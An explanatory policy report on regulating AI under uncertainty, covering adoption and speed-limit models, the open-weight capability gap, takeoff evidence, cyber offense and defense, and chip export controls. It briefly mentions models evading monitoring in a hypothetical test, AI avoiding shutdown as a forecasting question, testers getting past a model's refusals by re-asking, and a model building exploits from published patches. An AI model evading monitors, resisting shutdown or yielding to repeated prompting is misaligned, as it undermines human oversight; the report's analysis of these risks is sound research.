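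The answer changes if the planner can't withdraw AI from places that have already adopted it. The table gives the best first-period adoption under the same illustrative numbers.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should delay it in part of the economy in case the news is bad. A moderately pessimistic planner should allow it in part of the economy, because otherwise they would learn nothing. When planners learn by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning", they have no reason to speed up adoption. The prospect of learning then has no effect on first-period adoption if adoption is reversible, and tends to slow an optimistic planner down if it is irreversible.

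Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about how cautious to be than about how regulators get evidence of harm, and for AI both sides are partly right. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with a dangerous biological procedure without releasing the model. It can't easily find out how a generation of students will change their study habits, which is close to one of Gans's examples. The argument for adopting AI quickly is strongest where harm appears only in use, appears quickly, and stops when the product is withdrawn.

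The chance to learn by doing is a weak reason to adopt a technology whose harm could be catastrophic. In the two-period model, it always less than doubles the probability of harm that a planner should accept. If the damage were 400 instead of 4, learning would raise the acceptable probability from 0.25% to only about 0.47%. A longer future would raise it further, but full adoption is less informative than the model assumes if harm takes years to appear, as in Liski and Salanié's delayed catastrophes.

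### Testing on a few users first

In Gans's model, the planner learns more only by exposing more of the economy to the technology, but in practice a small trial is often enough. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can either release an algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users before releasing it widely or withdrawing it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about harm to other people, and bears little of that harm.

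The right size for the test depends on how quickly a larger sample adds information. If $\kappa$ users are enough to guarantee an answer, a test on $m$ users succeeds with probability $(m/\kappa)^a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. For a population of $N$, the best test size is

$$m = \kappa\left(a\Lambda\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$. The ratio $\Lambda$ compares the expected future gain per person from knowing the answer with the expected loss from each test user. Take a population of one million, with $\kappa$ at 10,000 and $a$ at 0.5. A regulator who puts the ratio at 1% would test on 2,500 people. A developer who puts it at 1.6%, having ignored most of the harm and underestimated the rest, would test on 6,400.

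Economists' usual remedy for such a gap is a tax equal to the harm done to others. It works here if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect the harm to happen, and so doesn't expect to pay. The regulator could charge in advance and add a surcharge for optimism, but it can't observe what developers believe, and they would all claim to be pessimists to get the lower rate. A single tax rate per user would at best get the balance right on average, because developers with different beliefs would respond with tests of different sizes.

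A limit of 2,500 users avoids this. Every developer in the model wants a test at least that large, so all of them test on exactly 2,500, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. The regulator then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage policy achieves the best possible outcome. They compare it to the "sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let firms try products on limited numbers of customers, and to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

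"Best possible" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs, which is a large assumption when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. If the developer is right, the limit only delays a useful product. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models competing research paths and finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk, but add that it works badly when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay.

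Their policy also depends on being able to withdraw a release. If release is irreversible, they conclude that the regulator should permit or forbid it based on present beliefs, because they model irreversibility by removing the second period altogether. In Gans's model, partial adoption can be worthwhile because a trial might permanently harm 2,500 people and still inform the decision about everyone else. A company can run such a trial on its own servers, but not with an open-weight model.

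### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't scale back down. Scaling up produces evidence, and so does staying at the same level over time. The company sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success.

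The regulator begins by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence. It then turns that path into a cap. If $\ell_t$ is the company's level in period $t$ and $\bar{\ell}_t$ is the cap, the company pays

$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar{\ell}_t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so it is free to do anything below the cap, and the penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive. Because the cap depends on the latest evidence, Koh and Sanguanmoo call it an adaptive speed limit.

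The following path is invented. It measures the scale of a company's largest model, with the starting level set at 100.

| Month | Evidence available to the regulator | Cap | Company's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | Tests at level 120 find nothing dangerous | 160 | 160 |
| 12 | Some models at level 160 evade monitoring in tests | 160 | 160 |
| 18, if the news is good | A longer study traces the evasion to a faulty test | 200 | 180 |
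| 18, if the news is bad | The study confirms the evasion | 160 | 160 |

The evidence at months 6 and 12 comes from doing, because the AI models had to exist before anyone could test them, while the evidence at month 18 comes from waiting. The cap never falls below a level the company has already reached, because reaching a level is permanent in the theoretical model. After the good news, the company stops at 180, below the cap, because its own tests have revealed a problem that the regulator doesn't know about.

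A simple calculation shows why the regulator holds the cap at month 12. Suppose that, for every six months, going from 160 to 200 brings society a benefit of 10 if the models are safe and a harm of 30 if they aren't. The probability of danger is 20%, and two years remain. Allowing the step at once is worth $4 \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30) = 8$. Waiting six months for the study and then going ahead only if the models are safe is worth $3 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 24$. A company that received the full benefit but bore only 5 of the 30 in harm would expect 28 from going ahead at once and 24 from waiting, so without the cap it would go ahead.

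Under Theorem 1, no other policy gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company might privately learn and however much keener than society it is. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology itself. The speed limit always does at least that well, because a company that is keener than society slows down only for reasons that would also make society want to slow down.

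Suppose that in the example, once the cap permits level 200, the company privately learns that the probability of danger is 70%. It would expect to lose 0.5 every six months by going ahead, so it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 18. If the company instead learns that the probability is 40%, it goes ahead, even though society's expected loss is 6. But the regulator would also have gone ahead, because it lacks that information.

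Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this second situation "weak optimism" in *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier model with only learning by doing. Because of it, they prefer a hard limit to a simple tax on development. Under such a tax, a company could remain just hopeful enough to keep paying and building, and society's losses may have no bound. A hard limit stops the company at a known level.

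Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will still want the policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, at every later stage, no alternative would do at least as well for the regulator against every type of company and better against some. Several policies share the speed limit's worst-case guarantee. They must all contain the same cap and can't penalise a company for going right up to it, but they could pay a company for getting close, for instance with a rebate. A regulator would later want to cancel the rebate, because a company without one is more willing to stop when it privately finds bad news. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain cap is the only time-consistent policy that offers the guarantee.

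Both theorems assume that the company is more eager to scale up than society is. If society gains more from success than the company does, as it might with a cheap medical tool, the company may go too slowly, and a cap can't speed it up. The guarantee also depends on how well informed the regulator is. An ill-informed regulator would choose a poor path if it ran the technology itself, and a cap set at that path guarantees only a poor result. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for hiring experts early.

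The speed limit remains the best policy in this sense if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows how fast safety work reduces the danger, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

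### Rivals and lost authority

All four models have one regulator, whose decisions determine how fast the technology advances. In reality, a rival country may not slow down. Gans notes that countries can learn from AI adoption elsewhere, which gives each a reason to let others take the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues analyze only one country and call international cooperation essential where harm crosses borders. Lancieri points out in *AI regulation* that countries and companies can also use the rules to protect their interests.

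In the speed-limit example, a rival can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the rival will go to level 200 whatever the regulator does, and its models can harm people in both countries. If those models would do more than two-thirds of the damage even if the regulator waited, going ahead at once is better than holding the cap at 160 for six months, but below that share the regulator should still wait.

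The models also assume that the regulator keeps its powers. Acemoglu and Lensman's example would require governments to hold back some sectors for 40 to 60 years. In Gans's model, with the numbers used above, the planner who puts the probability of harm at 35% should adopt AI everywhere if the chance of still being able to order a withdrawal is above about 80%, and nowhere if it is lower.

Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that governments may never act, even if action becomes warranted. Their second theorem shows that a regulator whose aims stay the same would keep the speed limit. A new government with different aims could still repeal it, and a legislature could stop funding its enforcement.

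## What waiting would reveal about lead, takeoff and the offense–defense balance

A speed limit that changes with the evidence works well only if the regulator gets good evidence. In 2026 researchers learned something about the size of the lead, the speed of takeoff, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Some of what they still don't know will become clear within months, but the rest may become clear only after a government has had to decide.

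### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the lead compare models that anyone can buy or download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counts back to the day a proprietary model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use that index to compare general ability, while Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, use a version built from cybersecurity tests.

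Two government bodies ran their own tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek's model and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Lifland and colleagues offer a rough judgement of the gap between the United States and China.

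| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with public proprietary models, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models with the proprietary frontier, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Best open-weight model with the proprietary frontier, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
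| AISI | Two open-weight models with the proprietary frontier, cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five fields, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | China with the United States, overall capability, mid-2026 | 4–8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model matched American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but only matched one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks. It scored 90% on a well-known public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is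 probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers.

CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

Easy tasks are of little use for comparing the two models, because both pass them. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 12 times as high. CAISI converts this gap into months by finding when American models passed the lower score. The same gap therefore equals fewer months when the leading models have been improving quickly.

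The lead also differs by field. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. The British and American government institutes tested its cybersecurity skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap also varied between cybersecurity tasks. AISI found that it was four months on short exercises and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations.

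The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. The best open-weight model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model hadn't changed. Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then drops. A single reading is therefore a poor guide to the trend, and the longer series disagree. AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so that gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the general gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

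A government needs to know the gap between countries, and none of these comparisons quite measures it. The best open-weight models are Chinese at the moment (the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind), but the gap between open and proprietary models can differ from the gap between countries. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If an American company used a model internally for five months before release and a Chinese company for one, the true American lead would be four months longer than the gap between release dates. Private models would also matter most in a takeoff, because developers would use their best models for research whether or not the public could buy them.

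A government considering a slowdown would also want to know how fast China could advance without American models to learn from. Lifland and colleagues guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the measured American lead is four to eight months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

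Time may partly test that claim. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes Chinese developers under pressure from both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and says they may fall nine months behind. If the gap widens, distillation may have mattered a great deal, but the chip restrictions could also explain the change, and nobody will be able to separate the two causes cleanly. Waiting another year would produce many more measurements of the gap between public models. It wouldn't show what companies hold privately, because that requires access to the companies. It also wouldn't show how China would fare during an American halt, which we could probably learn only from an actual halt.

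### Whether AI research is speeding up

The best evidence about takeoff speed comes from companies that use AI to do AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, failed three times in four at writing complex code for running models.

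Besides finishing assigned tasks, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each designed an experiment, saw the result, drew a conclusion and designed the next one. They were scored on how much computing they needed to reach a given result, compared with the best human expert, so a researcher who needed half as much would score 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3.

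The trend matters more for takeoff than the score does. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. If that continued for a year, a laboratory could get 16 times as much out of the same experimental computing. But the estimate is uncertain, because Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% confidence interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which implies a 5-fold to 130-fold rise in a year. Their test also supplies the research problem, and choosing a good problem may be the harder skill.

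Epoch AI used a different design and found weaker performance. It gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments and interpret the results. The apparent conflict with *TasteVal* may arise because the two tests measure different things. In a TasteVal problem, the model can use a score to check its progress, whereas much of Epoch's work is judged by whether an experienced colleague finds it convincing.

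How much of this has reached AI capabilities as a whole is also disputed. In September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Estimates of the benefit to programmers also vary widely. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, put their own speed-up at about fourfold on average. A study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measured a speed-up of between 4% and 20%, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than the earlier trend predicted. An acceleration would look like this at first, but a single model can also beat a trend through luck or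 good timing.

There is a simple reason why decisive evidence may come late. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the work of AI research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast as before. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again, from 10 times to 20. So a company can automate most of its research and see only moderate acceleration, and then see a great deal from a change so small that tests of individual tasks would barely register it. If the last tenth of the work resists automation, the speed-up stops at 10 times. Up to that point, a fast takeoff and a slow one produce the same data.

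The formula leaves out the time experiments take to run, which automating the researchers doesn't shorten, so *TasteVal* is informative. If models keep learning to get more from each experiment, limited computing power will hold back a takeoff less than many people expect. If the doubling time returns to 14 months, a very fast takeoff becomes less likely. A government that waits will learn which of these is happening, which will improve its estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is but won't settle the question.

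People could also take time to recognise the answer. Lifland and colleagues would start strict pacing around when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI, a milestone their team expects between 2027 and 2030. They warn that by the time people agree that AI has passed this milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones too. In an example they give, the takeoff from this milestone to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything lasts 18 months. If experts needed six months to agree that AI had passed the milestone, a third of the takeoff would be over before the government began to act.

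### Attackers, defenders and the time between them

Evidence about the offense–defense balance arrives fastest in cybersecurity, and events in 2026 came close to an experiment. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and several commentators predicted severe harm if everyone got such a model. Everyone had one by the autumn, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the first open-weight model with comparable abilities.

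More than a month after its release, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had been open-weight in April. A few weeks later, a rush of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, which people began calling "Black October", along with more reported hacks. Lambert largely stands by that view but is now nervous about it, and expects an expensive period in which the whole industry changes how it handles software.

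The same events can support either side. Defenders know about a flaw once it is disclosed, so a jump in disclosures might mean that they are finding flaws first. The risk to users depends on how many flaws are open to attack at any moment, which is roughly the number disclosed per month multiplied by the months it takes for a repair to reach users. If 10 serious flaws a month come to light in a product and repairs take two months to arrive, about 20 are open at once. If discoveries triple, about 60 are open, and repairs would have to arrive three times as fast to keep the number at 20. Old software has a limited number of flaws, and Lambert expects the rise to level off eventually. Until then, the balance depends on how quickly people install repairs, which AI speeds up much less than it speeds up discovery.

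Publishing a repair can even help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users get the updated browser, and each change points to the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 these published repairs, and it built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. One attack could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. This was a controlled test, and as Lambert notes, a criminal would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it. But the result suggests that defenders who find and fix more flaws without delivering the repairs faster could make their users less safe for a while.

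AISI treats the gap between proprietary and open-weight models as preparation time. If defenders get the best models first, they have four to seven months to fix the flaws those models find before anyone can download an equivalent without effective safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

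Whether a few months is long enough depends on the defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the dispute. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, and the company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a well-staffed technology company can adapt faster than a hospital. The balance would then favour defence at the company and attack at the hospital, so a government would need to know which kind of organisation it was trying to protect.

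A government could infer little about biology from a good result in cybersecurity. A software owner can remove a flaw at the source, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system, and defenders have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug. In other ways biology is harder for the attacker. A hacker can try an attack a thousand times an hour and see at once whether it works, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse an order.

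Evidence also accumulates faster for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Thousands of small cyber incidents happen each year, and people can learn from them without a disaster. Serious biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would reveal little, and governments have to rely on tests and expert judgement.

### How far new evidence would change people's minds

Even good evidence helps only if it changes people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

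The participants spent weeks reading and debating one another's arguments, but neither group changed its forecasts much. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the disagreement on average, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

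Invented numbers show how a good question can do little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose the worried group gives "yes" a 50% chance, and would raise its risk estimate from 20% to 22% after a "yes" or lower it to 18% after a "no". The sceptics give "yes" a 10% chance, and their estimate would be 1% after a "yes" and 0.02% after a "no". A "yes" would make both groups more worried and widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 21, while a "no" would narrow it to about 18. If the chance of a "yes" is 30%, midway between the two groups' views, the average gap afterwards would be 18.9 points, about 1 point less than before.

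The evidence could still change what the sceptics want the government to do. In the earlier example, a rule prevents a loss of 10,000 and costs 40 if it proves unnecessary. If the chance that the rule is needed is 0.12%, it isn't worth passing. At 1% it is, though the government could wait up to 17 months for a definitive answer if the window for acting closes at 3% a month. This eightfold increase can reverse the decision while barely narrowing the gap between experts' estimates in percentage points. A government that watches whether the evidence would change its own decision might therefore avoid a potentially endless wait for experts to agree.

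The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) looked for better questions. Researchers asked 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters which events on the way to a catastrophe would most change their minds, and drew up 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 under each possible outcome. The questions due to be answered in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This suggests people can learn more from waiting if they decide beforehand what to watch for. But the estimates came from only eight people, all superforecasters, so the study doesn't show how much these questions would change other people's estimates.

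In 2025 the institute checked predictions from a forecasting tournament it had held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and belief in long-term risk, so no one could tell from three years of results whose view of 2100 deserved more trust.

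Forecasts about a narrower danger changed much more. Also in 2025, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards such as screening DNA orders. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the institute and the testing group SecureBio checked, a model released in April 2025 appeared to have reached it already.

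### Leaving decisions to better-informed successors

Governments may also become better at using evidence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. This would create many hard problems at once, from new weapons to the legal status of digital minds, but it would also bring AI advisers able to forecast, analyse policies and draft agreements better than people can. For some problems, it therefore makes sense to wait and let better-informed successors decide.

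MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for problems that arrive, and opportunities that close, before AI advisers are available. If a small group uses advanced AI to seize power, good advice a year later won't help, because the people who receive it may not want to give the power back. They treat the first rules for claiming resources in space similarly, since whoever gets there early could make a later agreement irrelevant. They advise starting now in such cases, and otherwise avoiding commitments that would bind later decision-makers.

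The more the advice would improve, the longer it is worth waiting for. In the worked example without repeal, waiting for evidence that is right 80% of the time is worthwhile for up to 18 months. If an adviser could make that evidence certain, the limit would rise to 30 months.

Governments would also have to decide whether to trust an AI's advice on how fast AI should advance. An AI good enough to give that advice would be one of the systems under discussion, and the company that built it would have an interest in the answer. A government could check the AI's forecasts against events, but a fast takeoff would leave little time for that. Officials who plan to rely on such advice would need to test the AI systems on smaller decisions first, while they can still tell good advice from bad.

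## Chip export controls: when they were imposed and how they wear out

A government that waits for better evidence or better advisers needs its powers to stay effective while it waits. US controls on chips and chipmaking tools are the best-documented test of whether they do. Since 2018, three administrations have restricted China's access to this technology without knowing how important AI would become or how quickly China could replace the restricted products.

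### From ZTE to the October 2022 rule

In April 2018, the United States imposed the earliest of these controls, which was unrelated to AI. It banned American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. The United States lifted the ban within three months, but Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point that justified an aggressive pursuit of self-reliance, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS study from late 2024.

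In 2019, the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. That July, it persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. In 2020, it stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make chips for Huawei, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List. The SMIC restriction covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Many tools can make both older and newer chips, so SMIC could keep buying most of what it needed.

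The EUV decision has lasted best, although the government made it when it knew least about AI. ASML had not yet delivered an EUV machine to China, so Chinese factories had no chance to stockpile the machines. Huawei had more warning and, according to CSIS, built up enough American chips to last several years before the United States closed the gaps in its restrictions.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed much broader controls. It banned sales to China of the most powerful AI processors, including those made in foreign factories, and of American tools for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from servicing such tools in Chinese factories. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, explain that earlier administrations had tried to keep China a few generations behind. The new rule was meant to freeze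 Chinese chipmaking where it was.

BIS issued the controls 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had no idea what these chips would be worth. BIS knew that Nvidia was about to replace its best processor, the A100, with the much faster H100, and Rasser and Wolf consider this a key reason for the timing. It didn't know whether Japan and the Netherlands would adopt similar rules.

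This uncertainty mattered most for tools. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could offer substitutes for American machines within months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected a deal with the two governments to take up to nine months. Waiting for a deal would have given Chinese factories up to nine more months to buy American tools, while going ahead alone let them turn to other suppliers.

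Chinese factories also rushed to buy lithography machines, whose export the American rule left to the Dutch government to regulate. ASML's results show that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when new Dutch licensing rules took effect.

### Gaps that stayed open

The October 2022 rule covered processors that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, about $1 billion for delivery that year. Slower links waste time when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can avoid much of the delay with better software. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis of the R1 model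 that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and set limits based on computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but very fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before BIS began requiring a licence in April 2025.

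China also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory for its own AI chips, but BIS didn't restrict sales of it until December 2024, in a rule that covered more types of chipmaking tools as well. Four months earlier, Reuters had reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected such a rule. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory revenue in the first half of that year.

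Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, and lists rented capacity as one of the two largest parts. BIS acted on this in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

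The table shows how long each gap lasted.

| Gap | When governments closed it | Months after the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Dutch tools | July–September 2023, in part | 9–11 |
| Chips with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2023 | 12 |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | 26 |
| Weaker chips with fast memory (H20) | April 2025, reopened in July | 30 |
| Renting chips abroad | November 2026, above a threshold | 49 |
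| Older lithography machines | Still partly open | 50 so far |

Better evidence wouldn't have closed most of these gaps much sooner. Rasser and Wolf described the problems with allied tools and rented chips within ten weeks of the original rule. The government spent much of the delay negotiating with allies, whose companies stood to lose sales. The H20 is a partial exception. Its fast memory became more valuable once developers began building models that reason at length before answering, which BIS could hardly have predicted in 2023.

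### Reversals in 2025 and decisions in 2026

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those 18 months which parts of the rule were still valid.

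The H20 restriction lasted only three months. China had cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that Nvidia had to resume its sales before China would resume those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 anyway, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

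On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the American government receiving 25% of the proceeds. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

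In mid-July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that chip exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted temporary relief from a shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

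ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each company's American licence covers up to about 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, Bloomberg reported in November (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

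Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards tighter controls. In July, legislators added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) reported that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed.

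The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are one generation older than EUV. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that exported chips stay where the government has authorised them to be. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

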